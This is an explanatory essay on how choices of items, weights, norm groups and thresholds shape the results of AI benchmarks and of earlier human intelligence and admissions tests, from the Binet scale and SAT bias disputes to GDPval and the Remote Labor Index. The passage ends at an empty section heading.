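# How Item Selection, Weighting and Thresholds in AI Capability Evaluations Build In Expected Answers

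## What an evaluation score is made of

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or answering biology questions, marks each attempt, and combines the marks into a result. The result may be a percentage, a rank, or a verdict that the system has or lacks some ability. A fixed set of tasks with its marking rule is called a benchmark. Most systems tested this way are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and respond in ordinary language. Companies use the results to compare their products, and policy makers cite them as evidence of how capable and how risky a model is.

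The result of an AI capability evaluation depends on which tasks are included, how much weight each one gets and what score is taken to matter. The people who make these choices usually have some idea beforehand of which systems will do well. That expectation can influence their choices, so that the score partly repeats what they already believed. Psychologists faced the same problem in tests of human intelligence, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

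### The chain of choices

An evaluation starts from a construct, the ability that the evaluator wants to measure, such as "reasoning" or "able to plan laboratory work". Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the evaluator looks for tasks that call on it. All the tasks that would count make up the task population, which is usually vast and mostly unwritten. The evaluator writes or collects some of them into an item pool (an item is a single question or task) and selects the final test from that pool. Each item has a scoring rule, and each item or group of items has a weight, which fixes how much it counts in the total. The evaluator interprets the total against a comparison group, often human experts or earlier models, and sets a threshold, the score at which the verdict changes.

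*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes part of this chain for GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule gives credit for an exact match with the right answer. The paper also reviews 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78 percent defined their construct, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 17 percent drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks. About 12 percent took all their items from whatever dataset was at hand, and another 27 percent did so in part.

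Items chosen for convenience can reflect the purpose they were originally written for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that borrows the questions reveals little about how a model handles awkward numbers, even though the benchmark's designers never decided to leave those out.

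Scoring also leaves room for evaluators' choices, especially where answers are too long or too varied for exact matching. Evaluators then often use another language model as a judge, and they typically design it by intuition. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the design of such judges and found them right 96.5 percent of the time on average when they classified answers as accurate or not. The judges' leniency was far less stable, falling by 28.9 percentage points when they received detailed instructions and shifting by as much as 56.1 points when the researchers swapped one judge model for another.

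A score is more an inference than a direct measurement. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability at the task consists of. Even a plain average assumes that every question is equally informative.

### One pair of models, two winners

An evaluator gives two hypothetical models, A and B, a three-part test. The evaluator has decided on the items and the scoring but not the weights.

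| | Coding | Laboratory planning | Writing | Total, weights 60/20/20 | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 30 | 50 | 64 | 53.3 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 57 | 55 |

With 60 percent of the weight on coding and 20 percent on each of the other parts, A's total is 48 + 6 + 10 = 64 and B's is 36 + 10 + 11 = 57, so A leads. With equal weights, B leads 55 to 53.3. The models tie somewhere between those two weightings.

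Now suppose that both models' answers stay the same, and that a total of 60 means "dangerous" and obliges the developer to add safeguards. Model A reaches 60 under the first weighting, but neither model does under equal weights. The threshold affects the result as much as the weights do. At 50, both models count as dangerous under either weighting, and at 65, neither does.

The right weighting depends on what the test is for, and someone has to decide that, since it can't be read from the table. If the worry is automated hacking, heavy weight on coding makes sense. If the worry is help with a biological weapon, laboratory planning should probably dominate, and giving it 60 percent of the weight puts B ahead by 53 to 44. An evaluator who already thinks A is the alarming model will find the coding-heavy version natural.

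### How test builders judge a single item

Test builders usually select items using statistics about each one. Two simple ones are difficulty and the item-total correlation. Difficulty is the share of test-takers who get the item right, so a higher figure confusingly means an easier item. The item-total correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how strongly success on one item goes with a high score on the whole test. It is well above zero if strong test-takers tend to get the item right and weak ones tend to get it wrong, near zero if the item doesn't separate the two groups, and negative if strong test-takers do worse on it. Careful analysts leave the item out of the total so that it doesn't correlate with itself.

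*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies both statistics to 66 language models and 567 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. One question had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test. Others had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on these questions. The correlation alone doesn't show whether such a question has a wrong answer key, is ambiguously worded, or is a good question about something the rest of the test hardly covers.

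Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, on one scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. It is about 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and about 27 percent when it is one unit below. A common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates test-takers on either side of its difficulty. With a discrimination of 2, the chances one unit above and below become 88 and 12 percent.

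Under the Rasch model, two AI systems with the same number of right answers on the same items get the same ability estimate. Jo and Wilson point out that the estimates may differ once items vary in discrimination, because it then matters which items each system got right. Success on a sharply discriminating item counts for more. In effect, the method weights items based on the pattern of results, without anyone having argued that the items with more weight matter more.

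These tools also assume that a test measures a single ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show mathematically that if a model's total score captures everything the test can reveal about its ability, then the Rasch model holds and every item-total correlation must be positive. A negative correlation can therefore indicate a flawed question. They used this and related signals to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and experts who inspected the flagged questions found flaws in up to 84 percent of them. The reasoning is weaker when a test covers several distinct abilities because, as they acknowledge, sound items can then correlate negatively with one another.

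### Whether the score measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct and not something else. The classic statement of the idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It deals with qualities such as anxiety or intelligence, for which no single outside measure is good enough to serve as the standard. Trust in a test of such a quality builds gradually, as investigators set out what the construct should and should not be associated with and check whether the scores fit.

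One item in BBQ, a social bias benchmark made up of questions about stereotypes, describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on BBQ and dozens of other benchmarks. They found that the models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. If a developer reports high BBQ accuracy as evidence of fairness, the score may mostly reflect good reasoning. Only about half of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with any evidence of construct validity.

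### Three routes for an expectation

An expectation can enter a test by definition, when the evaluator decides what the ability is; by filter, when the evaluator keeps or drops items because of the results they give; or by revision, when the evaluator changes a finished test until its result looks right.

Defining a capability builds expected answers into an evaluation. Some of this is unavoidable, and much of it is legitimate. No one can test for "dangerous capability" without first deciding which capabilities are dangerous. Cronbach and Meehl ask that the definition be clear enough for others to reject. In their example, one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open assault on other people, and another also includes repressed hostility. Neither is mistaken, but evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. The definition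 becomes a problem when a test's builder leaves it unstated, because users then read their own into the score.

Test builders use expectations as evidence in known-groups validation. They give the test to groups that they already know, from another source, to be different, and check whether the scores differ as expected. Cronbach and Meehl cite the example of a scale of attitudes to the church, which was expected to give churchgoers and non-churchgoers different scores. If it hadn't, that would have been strong evidence against the scale.

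Abubakar, Wimmer and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of an Atrial Fibrillation Knowledge Assessment Tool (AFKAT)*, did this for a 21-question test of what people know about a common disorder of heart rhythm. They predicted that medical specialists would score highest, pharmacy students next and the general public lowest. The averages were 92.9 percent for the specialists, 87.6 for fourth-year students, 68.5 for second-year students and 53.4 for the public. (The gap between the specialists and the fourth-year students was small enough to be chance.)

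The groups' difference rests on training rather than on the test, and the prediction could have failed, so this is not circular. Cronbach and Meehl add that the match should be only rough. Some people who never attend church think well of it, so a scale that perfectly separated churchgoers from non-churchgoers would be measuring attendance rather than attitude. They also describe how people come to trust a good instrument more than the expectation they first checked it against. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot, and now they trust it over their own sense of touch.

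The practice fails when the supposedly known difference is what the evaluation is meant to test. An evaluator who wants to find out whether a new model is more capable than an old one cannot validate the test by checking that the new model scores higher.

**Filtering** can favour certain results even when the evaluator has none in mind. A common rule drops items with a low item-total correlation, and Abubakar and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.2. The rule catches broken questions, but the total comes from the items already in the pool, so the rule also favours whatever the pool mostly contains.

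Model A is better at coding, and model B is better at laboratory planning. Suppose the same trade-off holds across many models and most of the items in the pool test coding. The laboratory items will then correlate weakly or negatively with the total score, and a routine clean-up will remove them. The resulting test will be more consistent, and A's lead on it will be larger. Psychologists call a version of this the attenuation paradox. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022) explains that choosing items for their agreement with one another narrows a test until it covers only part of the construct. Builders of intelligence and admissions tests have also filtered items by differences between groups of people, with larger consequences.

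An evaluator can build in an expected answer by revising the test after seeing the result. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses a study that linked men's arm circumference and social class to their views on redistributing wealth. The expected effect was not statistically significant among the American subjects when the researchers used a questionnaire scale from the Danish part of the study. They noticed that two of its questions were unreliable in the United States, where the European-style market intervention they described might sound odd. The researchers removed the two questions, and the effect became significant. Their reason is sensible, but the published analysis cannot show whether they would have looked for it if the effect had appeared the first time.

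Abubakar and colleagues flagged questions as possibly ambiguous when fewer than half of their respondents answered them correctly, and reworded four. This check would have missed an ambiguous question that most people happened to answer correctly, so even careful repairs of this kind will tend to raise scores.

None of this requires bad faith. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn attributed flexible data analysis in psychology to ambiguity about how best to make decisions, combined with the researcher's desire for a particular result. An evaluator can stop checking when the answer looks plausible without feeling that they are cheating.

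The bias can raise or lower a score. Someone who expects a model to be dangerous may search for the tasks it does best on, while someone who expects it to be harmless may accept a failure without checking whether the task was sound. Faulty items alone can make a strong model look weak. About 5 percent of the questions in GSM8K were invalid, and with those questions included, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom among the models compared. An evaluator who had expected it to be weak would have seen no reason to check the answer key. Truong and colleagues report that it ranked second after the benchmark was revised.

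## How items were kept or dropped on intelligence and admissions tests

In 1905 Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, and his colleague Théodore Simon published a set of short tasks to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Three years later they sorted the tasks by age. They tried each task on children of different ages and assigned it to the age at which most children, usually between two-thirds and three-quarters, could do it. A child who managed the tasks up to the eight-year level had a mental age of eight. Psychologists later divided mental age by real age and multiplied by 100 to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ, so a six-year-old with a mental age of eight has an IQ of 133.

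This method needs no theory of what intelligence is, but it builds in the expectation that intelligence grows through childhood. Test makers left out any task on which ten-year-olds did no better than six-year-olds. That is a reasonable way to define the construct, but it means that nobody can use the rising scores as evidence that intelligence rises with age.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, adapted the scale for American children. Terman, Lyman and colleagues report in *The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale* that Binet's 1908 version was uneven, with an IQ of 110 at age six equivalent to no more than 100 at nine or 90 at twelve. To fix this, they worked backwards from the result they wanted, which was for each age group's median mental age to equal its median real age. Where it didn't, they moved tasks up or down the scale or changed the standard for passing.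 They had written down the children's answers word for word, so they could mark the same answers again under a new standard. They needed three rounds of revision to make the medians match.

The finished scale gave a median IQ close to 100 at every age from 4 to 14. Terman's team said plainly that they had arranged this. There is nothing wrong with doing so, since 100 means average for one's age.

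To decide which tasks to keep, Terman and colleagues split the children of each age into three groups by IQ (below 90, 90 to 109, and 110 or above) and counted how many in each group passed each task. They kept a task only if the top group passed it decidedly more often than the bottom group. This method resembles the later item-total correlation and is circular in the same way, because the IQs came from the same tasks being judged. They accepted this, writing that a task that met this criterion "stands or falls with the scale as a whole".

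The team asked teachers to rate the children's intelligence as an outside check on the test, and the ratings correlated 0.48 with IQ. In some of the comparisons with school records and ratings, the test result and the school's assessment differed by two steps on a five-step scale for about one child in ten. The team investigated these cases and concluded that practically all of them could be explained without doubting the test. It reasonably suggested that teachers had compared older children who had been held back with their younger classmates, which made the older ones look average. But the team doesn't describe investigating the children on whom test and teacher agreed, and it used the same teachers' ratings as supporting evidence elsewhere in the paper.

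### Who counted as average

Norming gives a score meaning by comparing it with the scores of a chosen group. Terman's group was about 1,000 children from schools in communities of average social status. The team also tested foreign-born children but left them out of the results, so any immigrant child who later took the test was compared with a group that excluded children like them. The team based the adult levels on 400 adults, including 30 businessmen, 40 high-school students, 150 "migrating unemployed" and 150 delinquents.

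These choices mattered because schools and institutions used the scale widely. In 1937, *Time* reported that some 250,000 people in the United States had their IQs scored with it the previous year. Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill were then publishing a new revision in their book *Measuring Intelligence*. According to a contemporary review with the same title, they based the revision's norms on a much larger and more representative sample, though all the children in it were still white and American-born.

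Norms also go out of date. Grégoire (2024) notes in *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls* that average performance on intelligence tests has risen in all industrialised countries since the 1950s. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. The rise doesn't show in published averages because test publishers periodically draw a new norm group and reset the average to 100.

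Suppose the first norm group averages 40 right answers, set to an IQ of 100, and each right answer is worth one IQ point. Twenty years later children average 46, which is an IQ of 106 on the old norms. The publisher then sets 46 to 100, so a child with 40 right answers now has an IQ of 94 instead of 100. The rise shows up only if someone compares the raw scores or gives the same people the old and new versions. A leaderboard that ranks AI models only against one another has the same limitation, because it shows which model leads but not whether the whole field has improved.

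### Tasks on which boys and girls differed

In the data for the first Stanford revision, girls had slightly higher IQs than boys up to age 13, and boys were ahead at 14. Terman and colleagues did not remove the difference. They compared it with teachers' ratings and school records and concluded that the girls' lead was probably real. They attributed the boys' lead at 14 to school promotion, which had already moved more of the girls to high school and so out of the sample. They thought the difference, at 2 to 4 percent, was too small to matter in practice.

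By 1937 the approach to individual tasks had changed. Terman and Merrill dropped a few from their trial versions because boys and girls performed very differently on them, which they took as a sign that the tasks were unfair. David Wechsler, whose intelligence scales later became the most widely used, did much the same. Grégoire confirms that the early test builders admitted setting aside tasks they considered unfair to one sex.

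The case for doing so is that general intelligence ought to show across many tasks, so a large gap on one task more likely comes from something peculiar to that task, such as a skill that boys practised more than girls. That may well be right, but it starts from the expectation that the sexes are about equal in general intelligence, so an equal average on the finished test is weak evidence that they are.

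Near-equal scores for boys and girls are still some evidence even when the test builders dropped the tasks with the largest differences, because dropping those tasks doesn't force a tie. Suppose girls lead by two points on each of five tasks and boys lead by ten on a sixth, so that the average gap is zero. A builder who drops the sixth task as unfair is left with a test on which girls lead. If the builders removed only a few tasks from a long list, near-equality on the rest shows that boys and girls score alike on that range of tasks, though not that they would score alike on a different range.

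Grégoire considers the effect of the dropped tasks marginal. Seven of the 11 subtests in Wechsler's first adult scale came from tests that the US Army used in 1917 to select soldiers, and he sees no sign that the Army cared about fairness to women. His French data partly support him. On the edition of Wechsler's children's scale published in France in 1981, boys' average IQ was about 3 points (0.19 standard deviations) above girls'. The difference was small but statistically significant, so that edition, at least, was not adjusted until boys and girls scored the same. From the 2005 edition onwards, the difference was no longer significant.

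Grégoire, a scientific adviser on several editions, suggests social causes such as longer schooling for girls. Changes between editions in the subtests that make up the total could also have contributed. On the 2016 edition, girls led by 0.31 standard deviations on processing speed, while boys led by 0.18 on a subtest of reasoning with weights. A total that counted speed more heavily would have favoured girls.

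Dwyer, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the non-profit organisation that developed the SAT college admissions test, thought ETS had balanced men's and women's scores only when doing so suited an expectation. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of such tests, summarises her 1976 article in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002). In the early 1970s, ETS changed the content of the verbal section on the assumption that men's and women's scores should balance. It could have done the same for mathematics, where men led, but didn't. Dwyer suspected unconscious sexism. In 1973 Donlon, also at ETS, showed that changing the mix of question types could have widened the men's lead in mathematics from about 40 points to about 60, or narrowed it to about 20.

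Terman's team had treated social class differently from how Terman later treated sex. Children from homes that teachers rated "inferior" had a median IQ of 93, against 107 for those from "superior" homes. Terman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to inborn ability and rejected judging children against their own class. They argued, among other things, that the influence of home should build up with age, yet the correlation between class and IQ fell from 0.43 among the younger children to 0.29 among the older ones. The correlation might also have fallen because school was reducing the effect of home. Terman's team describes no attempt to find and remove the tasks with the largest class gaps. The size of a gap doesn't show whether the item is faulty or the groups differ.

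### Why good SAT questions show group gaps

ETS tried out new SAT questions in an unscored section of the real test, and students couldn't tell which section it was. Its statisticians then calculated each question's difficulty and item-total correlation, and rejected questions that high scorers were no more likely than low scorers to get right.

Jay Rosner, a critic of admissions tests, examined the questions this procedure kept. His *On White Preferences* (The Nation, 2003) reports that on the October 1998 SAT, a higher percentage of white than of Black students answered each of the 138 questions correctly. The gap was around 20 percentage points on about a fifth of them. He also found questions that ETS had tried out and rejected on which Black students did better. One asked for two words to complete a sentence about an actor's bearing on stage, and Black students' success rate was 8 percentage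 points higher. Rosner couldn't say why they did better on it. He explained the overall pattern by noting that high scorers were more likely to be white, so a rule that keeps questions high scorers get right will tend to keep questions white students get right. He didn't accuse ETS of intending this.

Some simple algebra shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose that one trait drives success on every question. Let D be the gap between two groups' averages on that trait, in standard deviations. Let λ, the question's loading, be the correlation between the trait and success on the question. Then, with everything on a standard scale,

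result on item i = λᵢ × trait + everything else

If "everything else" averages out the same in both groups, it drops out of the difference between them, and what remains is

expected gap on item i = λᵢ × D

If D is one standard deviation, items with loadings of 0.3 and 0.6 have expected gaps of 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. On a long test, the item-total correlation is close to the loading, so a test builder who keeps the items with the highest correlations also keeps the items with the largest gaps, even without looking at data on race.

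Higher loadings make the total score a more exact measure of the trait, so the gap on the total moves closer to D but cannot exceed it. If 40 items all load at 0.6 instead of 0.3, the gap on each item doubles, but the gap on the total grows by only about a tenth, from about 0.89 of D to about 0.98.

Testers had been making essentially this reply since well before Rosner wrote. If two groups really differ on what a test measures, for any reason, such as unequal schools, then every good question should show a gap in the same direction, so a difference in scores doesn't prove bias. *Conceptualizations of Test Bias and Adverse Impact* (Tesh, 1990) uses height as an example: if any difference between groups were bias, measuring height in inches would be biased against women.

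The reply is correct, but it shows only that Rosner's count of 138 out of 138 is compatible with a real difference. A false difference could produce the same count. Suppose most questions in the pool also reward something irrelevant, such as familiarity with a certain style of English, and white students have more of it. The filter selects for whatever most of the pool rewards, so it keeps these questions. Because two traits now affect the answers, the algebra above no longer holds, and selection can push the gap beyond the true difference in ability. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires evidence from outside the test, such as how students with the same score later perform at college.

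### The Golden Rule settlement

By the time Rosner wrote, ETS had been through a long lawsuit about gaps on individual questions. In October 1975 Illinois began using a new ETS exam to license insurance agents. J. Patrick Rooney, head of the Golden Rule Insurance Company, said only about 31 percent of candidates passed it at first, compared with 60 to 70 percent on the old one, and that its effect on Black candidates was worse still. ETS modified the test in May 1976, and the overall pass rate rose to between 70 and 75 percent. Complaints from the industry died down, but the racial gap remained.

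Golden Rule and five people who had failed the examination, three of them Black, sued ETS and the state's insurance department that year. They argued that the examination was not related closely enough to an agent's work and that it discriminated by race. A trial court dismissed the case twice, an appeal court reinstated it in 1980, and the parties settled in November 1984. ETS admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages.

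In the last year before the new rules took effect, 83 percent of white candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates passed the life insurance examination, according to figures ETS had to publish under the settlement. On the accident and health examination, 74 percent of white candidates and 41 percent of Black candidates passed.

The settlement required ETS to prefer questions that met two conditions, each with some allowance for chance. At least 40 percent of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates together had to answer the question correctly, and the success rates of Black and white candidates could differ by no more than 15 percentage points. ETS had to build the test from these questions, starting with those that had the smallest gaps, as long as there were enough to cover the required content. If there were not enough, it could use other questions, again taking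 those with the smallest gaps first.

Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, reports that Golden Rule's side called the settlement a precedent, while ETS said it had "zero legal significance". Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped shape the rules for Golden Rule, defended them by arguing that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no plausible reason to use the one with the larger racial gap. ETS's lawyer replied that the rules would have little effect on the test's content or the groups' results, and that ETS expected the "overwhelming majority" of its existing questions to meet the standard.

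The settlement covered two examinations in one state, but campaigners and legislators wanted similar rules elsewhere. A 1985 settlement over Alabama's teacher tests set a preferred gap of no more than 5 points. Legislatures in California, New York, Wisconsin, Massachusetts and Texas considered bills with similar rules, though none had become law when Tesh wrote.

In January 1987 Gregory Anrig, the president of ETS, said publicly that he had been wrong to settle. Later that year he wrote that the rules had been cumbersome, had not improved the tests and had apparently not narrowed the gap. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, wrote that there was significant evidence that the settlement worked. Neither account is neutral, because Anrig was defending ETS's other tests from the same rules, and the 1989 paper was by Golden Rule's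 consultant and two partners in the law firm that represented the company.

### What the rules would do to a test

Most testing specialists objected that the raw gap between groups on a question is a poor sign of bias. The Rasch model illustrates why. In this model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose two people, each typical of their group, are one unit apart in ability and answer three questions. The questions are fair by construction because the same formula governs both people's answers.

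| Question | Stronger group | Weaker group | Gap in points | Preferred under the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (three units below the midpoint) | 97% | 92% | 5 | Yes |
| Middling (at the midpoint) | 62% | 38% | 24 | No |
| Very hard (three units above the midpoint) | 8% | 3% | 5 | No |

The rules exclude the moderately difficult question because the gap between groups is too large, and the hard question because it is too difficult. They keep the easy question, which is the least useful of the three for distinguishing competent insurance agents from incompetent ones. A biased question could also pass if it was easy enough.

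Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, applied the settlement's rules to real SAT questions. Only 25 of 85 verbal questions qualified. Many of the rejected questions were hard ones on which Black and white students had done about equally well, so removing them could widen the gap in total scores. Linn and Drasgow concluded that the rules didn't detect biased questions and might reduce the test's validity and its reliability, or how consistently it measures.

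According to Tesh, Marco (1988), in *Does the Use of Test Assembly Procedures Proposed in Legislation*, tried four versions of such rules on simulated SATs. Only about 15 percent of the questions met both of the settlement's conditions. Some versions narrowed the gap between Black and white students and others widened it. Under the version closest to the settlement, the reliability of the verbal test fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Black students and from 0.90 to 0.85 for white students, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The mathematics test lost little reliability.

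The profession preferred an alternative called differential item functioning (DIF), which compares members of the two groups who have been matched on ability. Not all the critics rejected Shapiro's argument, however. The psychologist Lloyd Bond agreed in 1987 that the settlement's fixed numbers were misguided, but he saw nothing wrong in principle with considering group differences. Builders of most tests write many more questions than they need. Bond thought that when two questions had essentially the same correlation with the total score, the group gap could reasonably help decide between them.

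Shapiro and colleagues also noted that a licensing test is hard to check against job performance, because people who fail it never get the job and their performance can't be measured. They wrote that the testing industry relied on content validity alone, which is a judgment of whether the questions cover the right material.

### Experiments that moved the gap on purpose

The best direct test came from ETS. In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) tried to make the score gap between the two groups as large and as small as they could while keeping content and average difficulty the same. They used two types of question from a graduate admissions test, and gave their forms to random samples of test-takers alongside forms built in the ordinary way. They concluded that a test builder can manipulate the gap within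 those limits, so two forms that look equivalent by content and average difficulty can produce different gaps between groups.

Narrowing the gap made the tests less consistent, as Tesh's account of the experiment shows.

| | Ordinary form | Form built to minimise the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First question type: average item-total correlation | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| First question type: reliability | 0.77 | 0.71 |
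| Second question type: average item-total correlation | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Second question type: reliability | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The gap-minimising forms were less reliable than the ordinary forms for both Black and white test-takers. To match the ordinary forms' reliability, the first would have to be about 37 percent longer and the second about 61 percent longer, according to a standard formula relating reliability to test length.

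Lower reliability also narrows a gap by itself. Random error spreads scores out, so the same difference between group averages is smaller relative to the spread. If a single trait lies behind the scores, the drop in reliability from 0.69 to 0.58 would shrink the gap on the second question type by about 8 percent, measured in standard deviations, even if the new questions were no fairer than the old ones.

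A serious weakness of the experiment is that only 64 Black test-takers took the forms built to minimise the gap, while more than a thousand white test-takers took each form. With a group that small, an estimate of the gap could easily be off by a quarter of a standard deviation either way, and the reliabilities for Black test-takers are also uncertain. The gap-minimising forms correlated better with students' self-reported college grades (0.21 and 0.27, against 0.18 and 0.25). But this is hardly evidence that the new forms were better, because the differences are tiny, many students reported no grades, and the test wasn't meant to predict them.

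Tesh had a larger sample and a more useful measure, the students' later performance. She took the results of 1,807 students on Georgia's eighth-grade reading and mathematics tests in 1986 and on the state's basic skills tests in 1987, at the start of tenth grade. She then rescored each test using only the questions that met the Golden Rule conditions, so she could check how well the original and trimmed tests predicted the later scores.

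The average scores of Black and white students did move closer together, a result that could not be assumed from the SAT studies. This may be because state tests of basic skills contain fewer very hard questions, so the rules remove fewer of the hard items on which both groups do equally badly. But the trimmed tests were less reliable, and their items correlated less well with the total. They also predicted later scores less accurately for both groups, especially for white students. Tesh found no consistent reduction in bias. One of the original tests had predicted later results differently for Black and white students, and trimming it made that difference larger.

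These results come from tests of people, but the trade-off arises from how item scores add up to a total, so it applies to AI models too. If an evaluator removes questions because two families of models differ on them, the families' scores will probably move closer together. The evaluator should then check whether the shortened test still predicts performance on other tasks.

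## Deciding which work the tasks should represent

The Golden Rule settlement governed how ETS chose among questions it already had. Before choosing questions, test designers decide which work the questions should represent.

A survey researcher would define the task population, find a list of its tasks and draw items from that list at random. The score on those items then estimates the score on the whole population, with a calculable margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark builders do this. Often no list exists. For example, nobody has catalogued every task that calls for reasoning. So builders use tasks that are already available, that a program can mark, or that they know from their own jobs.

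A hypothetical model shows what this can do to a score.

| Type of work | Share of the population | Share of a convenient collection | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Design | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Programming | 20% | 30% | 60% |

The overall score is the sum, over the types of work, of each type's share multiplied by the success rate on it:

score = Σ (share of type k × success rate on type k)

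That gives 21 + 2.5 + 12 = 35.5 percent for the population and 42 + 0.5 + 18 = 60.5 percent for the convenient collection. A random sample of 240 tasks would usually give a result within about 6 points of 35.5, and a sample ten times larger within about 2. A convenient collection ten times larger would still give about 60 percent.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the high jump. An athlete who has succeeded in 85 percent of their jumps may be good or bad, depending on how high the bars were.

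Paid work is a good place to study the problem because lists of it exist. In 2025, two groups used such lists and formed opposite impressions of what AI could do.

### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages that were also mostly digital. To decide what was digital, they had GPT-4o classify every task listed for each occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

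Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product. At least three people reviewed each task. The team left out physical work and tasks that need extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people.

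For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's product with a model's, both unlabeled, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The professionals may have recognized some of the models' products by their writing habits. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time, and the paper concluded that the best models were approaching experts in quality.

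### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built their test from individual freelance jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier tests of AI agents concentrated on software, web research and writing, while freelance work is far more varied. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid freelancers an average of $41 to supply projects they had already finished. The final 240 projects include product animations, floor plans and jewellery designs. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633.

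Mazeika and colleagues' final set covers 23 of the 64 categories. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client, and work whose success takes time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that evaluators couldn't view in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects.

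Evaluators then decided, by a majority of three votes, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent.

Both teams stated how they defined their population, so readers can dispute the definition. The benchmarks' names suggest broader coverage than those definitions provide. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that there is far more remote labour than the Remote Labor Index represents, and many more sources of GDP than GDPval captures. Neither set of tasks is a random sample. GDPval depends on what its experts chose to write up, and the Remote Labor Index on what freelancers were willing and authorised to sell. Mazeika and colleagues did check that their projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs,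 but similar length doesn't show that the projects are representative in how hard they are for AI.

### How the scores moved in 2026

| | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| At release, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | no comparable figure | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
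| November 2026 | no comparable figure | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The February figures come from Brand and Burnham. The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure is Anthropic's, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which also gives 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

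Newer GDPval results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which an AI model compares the work products. Vellum, a software company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1853 points and Claude Opus 5 at 1824 on the second edition of GDPval-AA. These points rank models but don't measure the share of professionals they match.

AI systems' near-total failure on the Remote Labor Index in late 2025 lasted about a year. By November 2026, the best score was close to GDPval's starting score.

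### What could explain the gap

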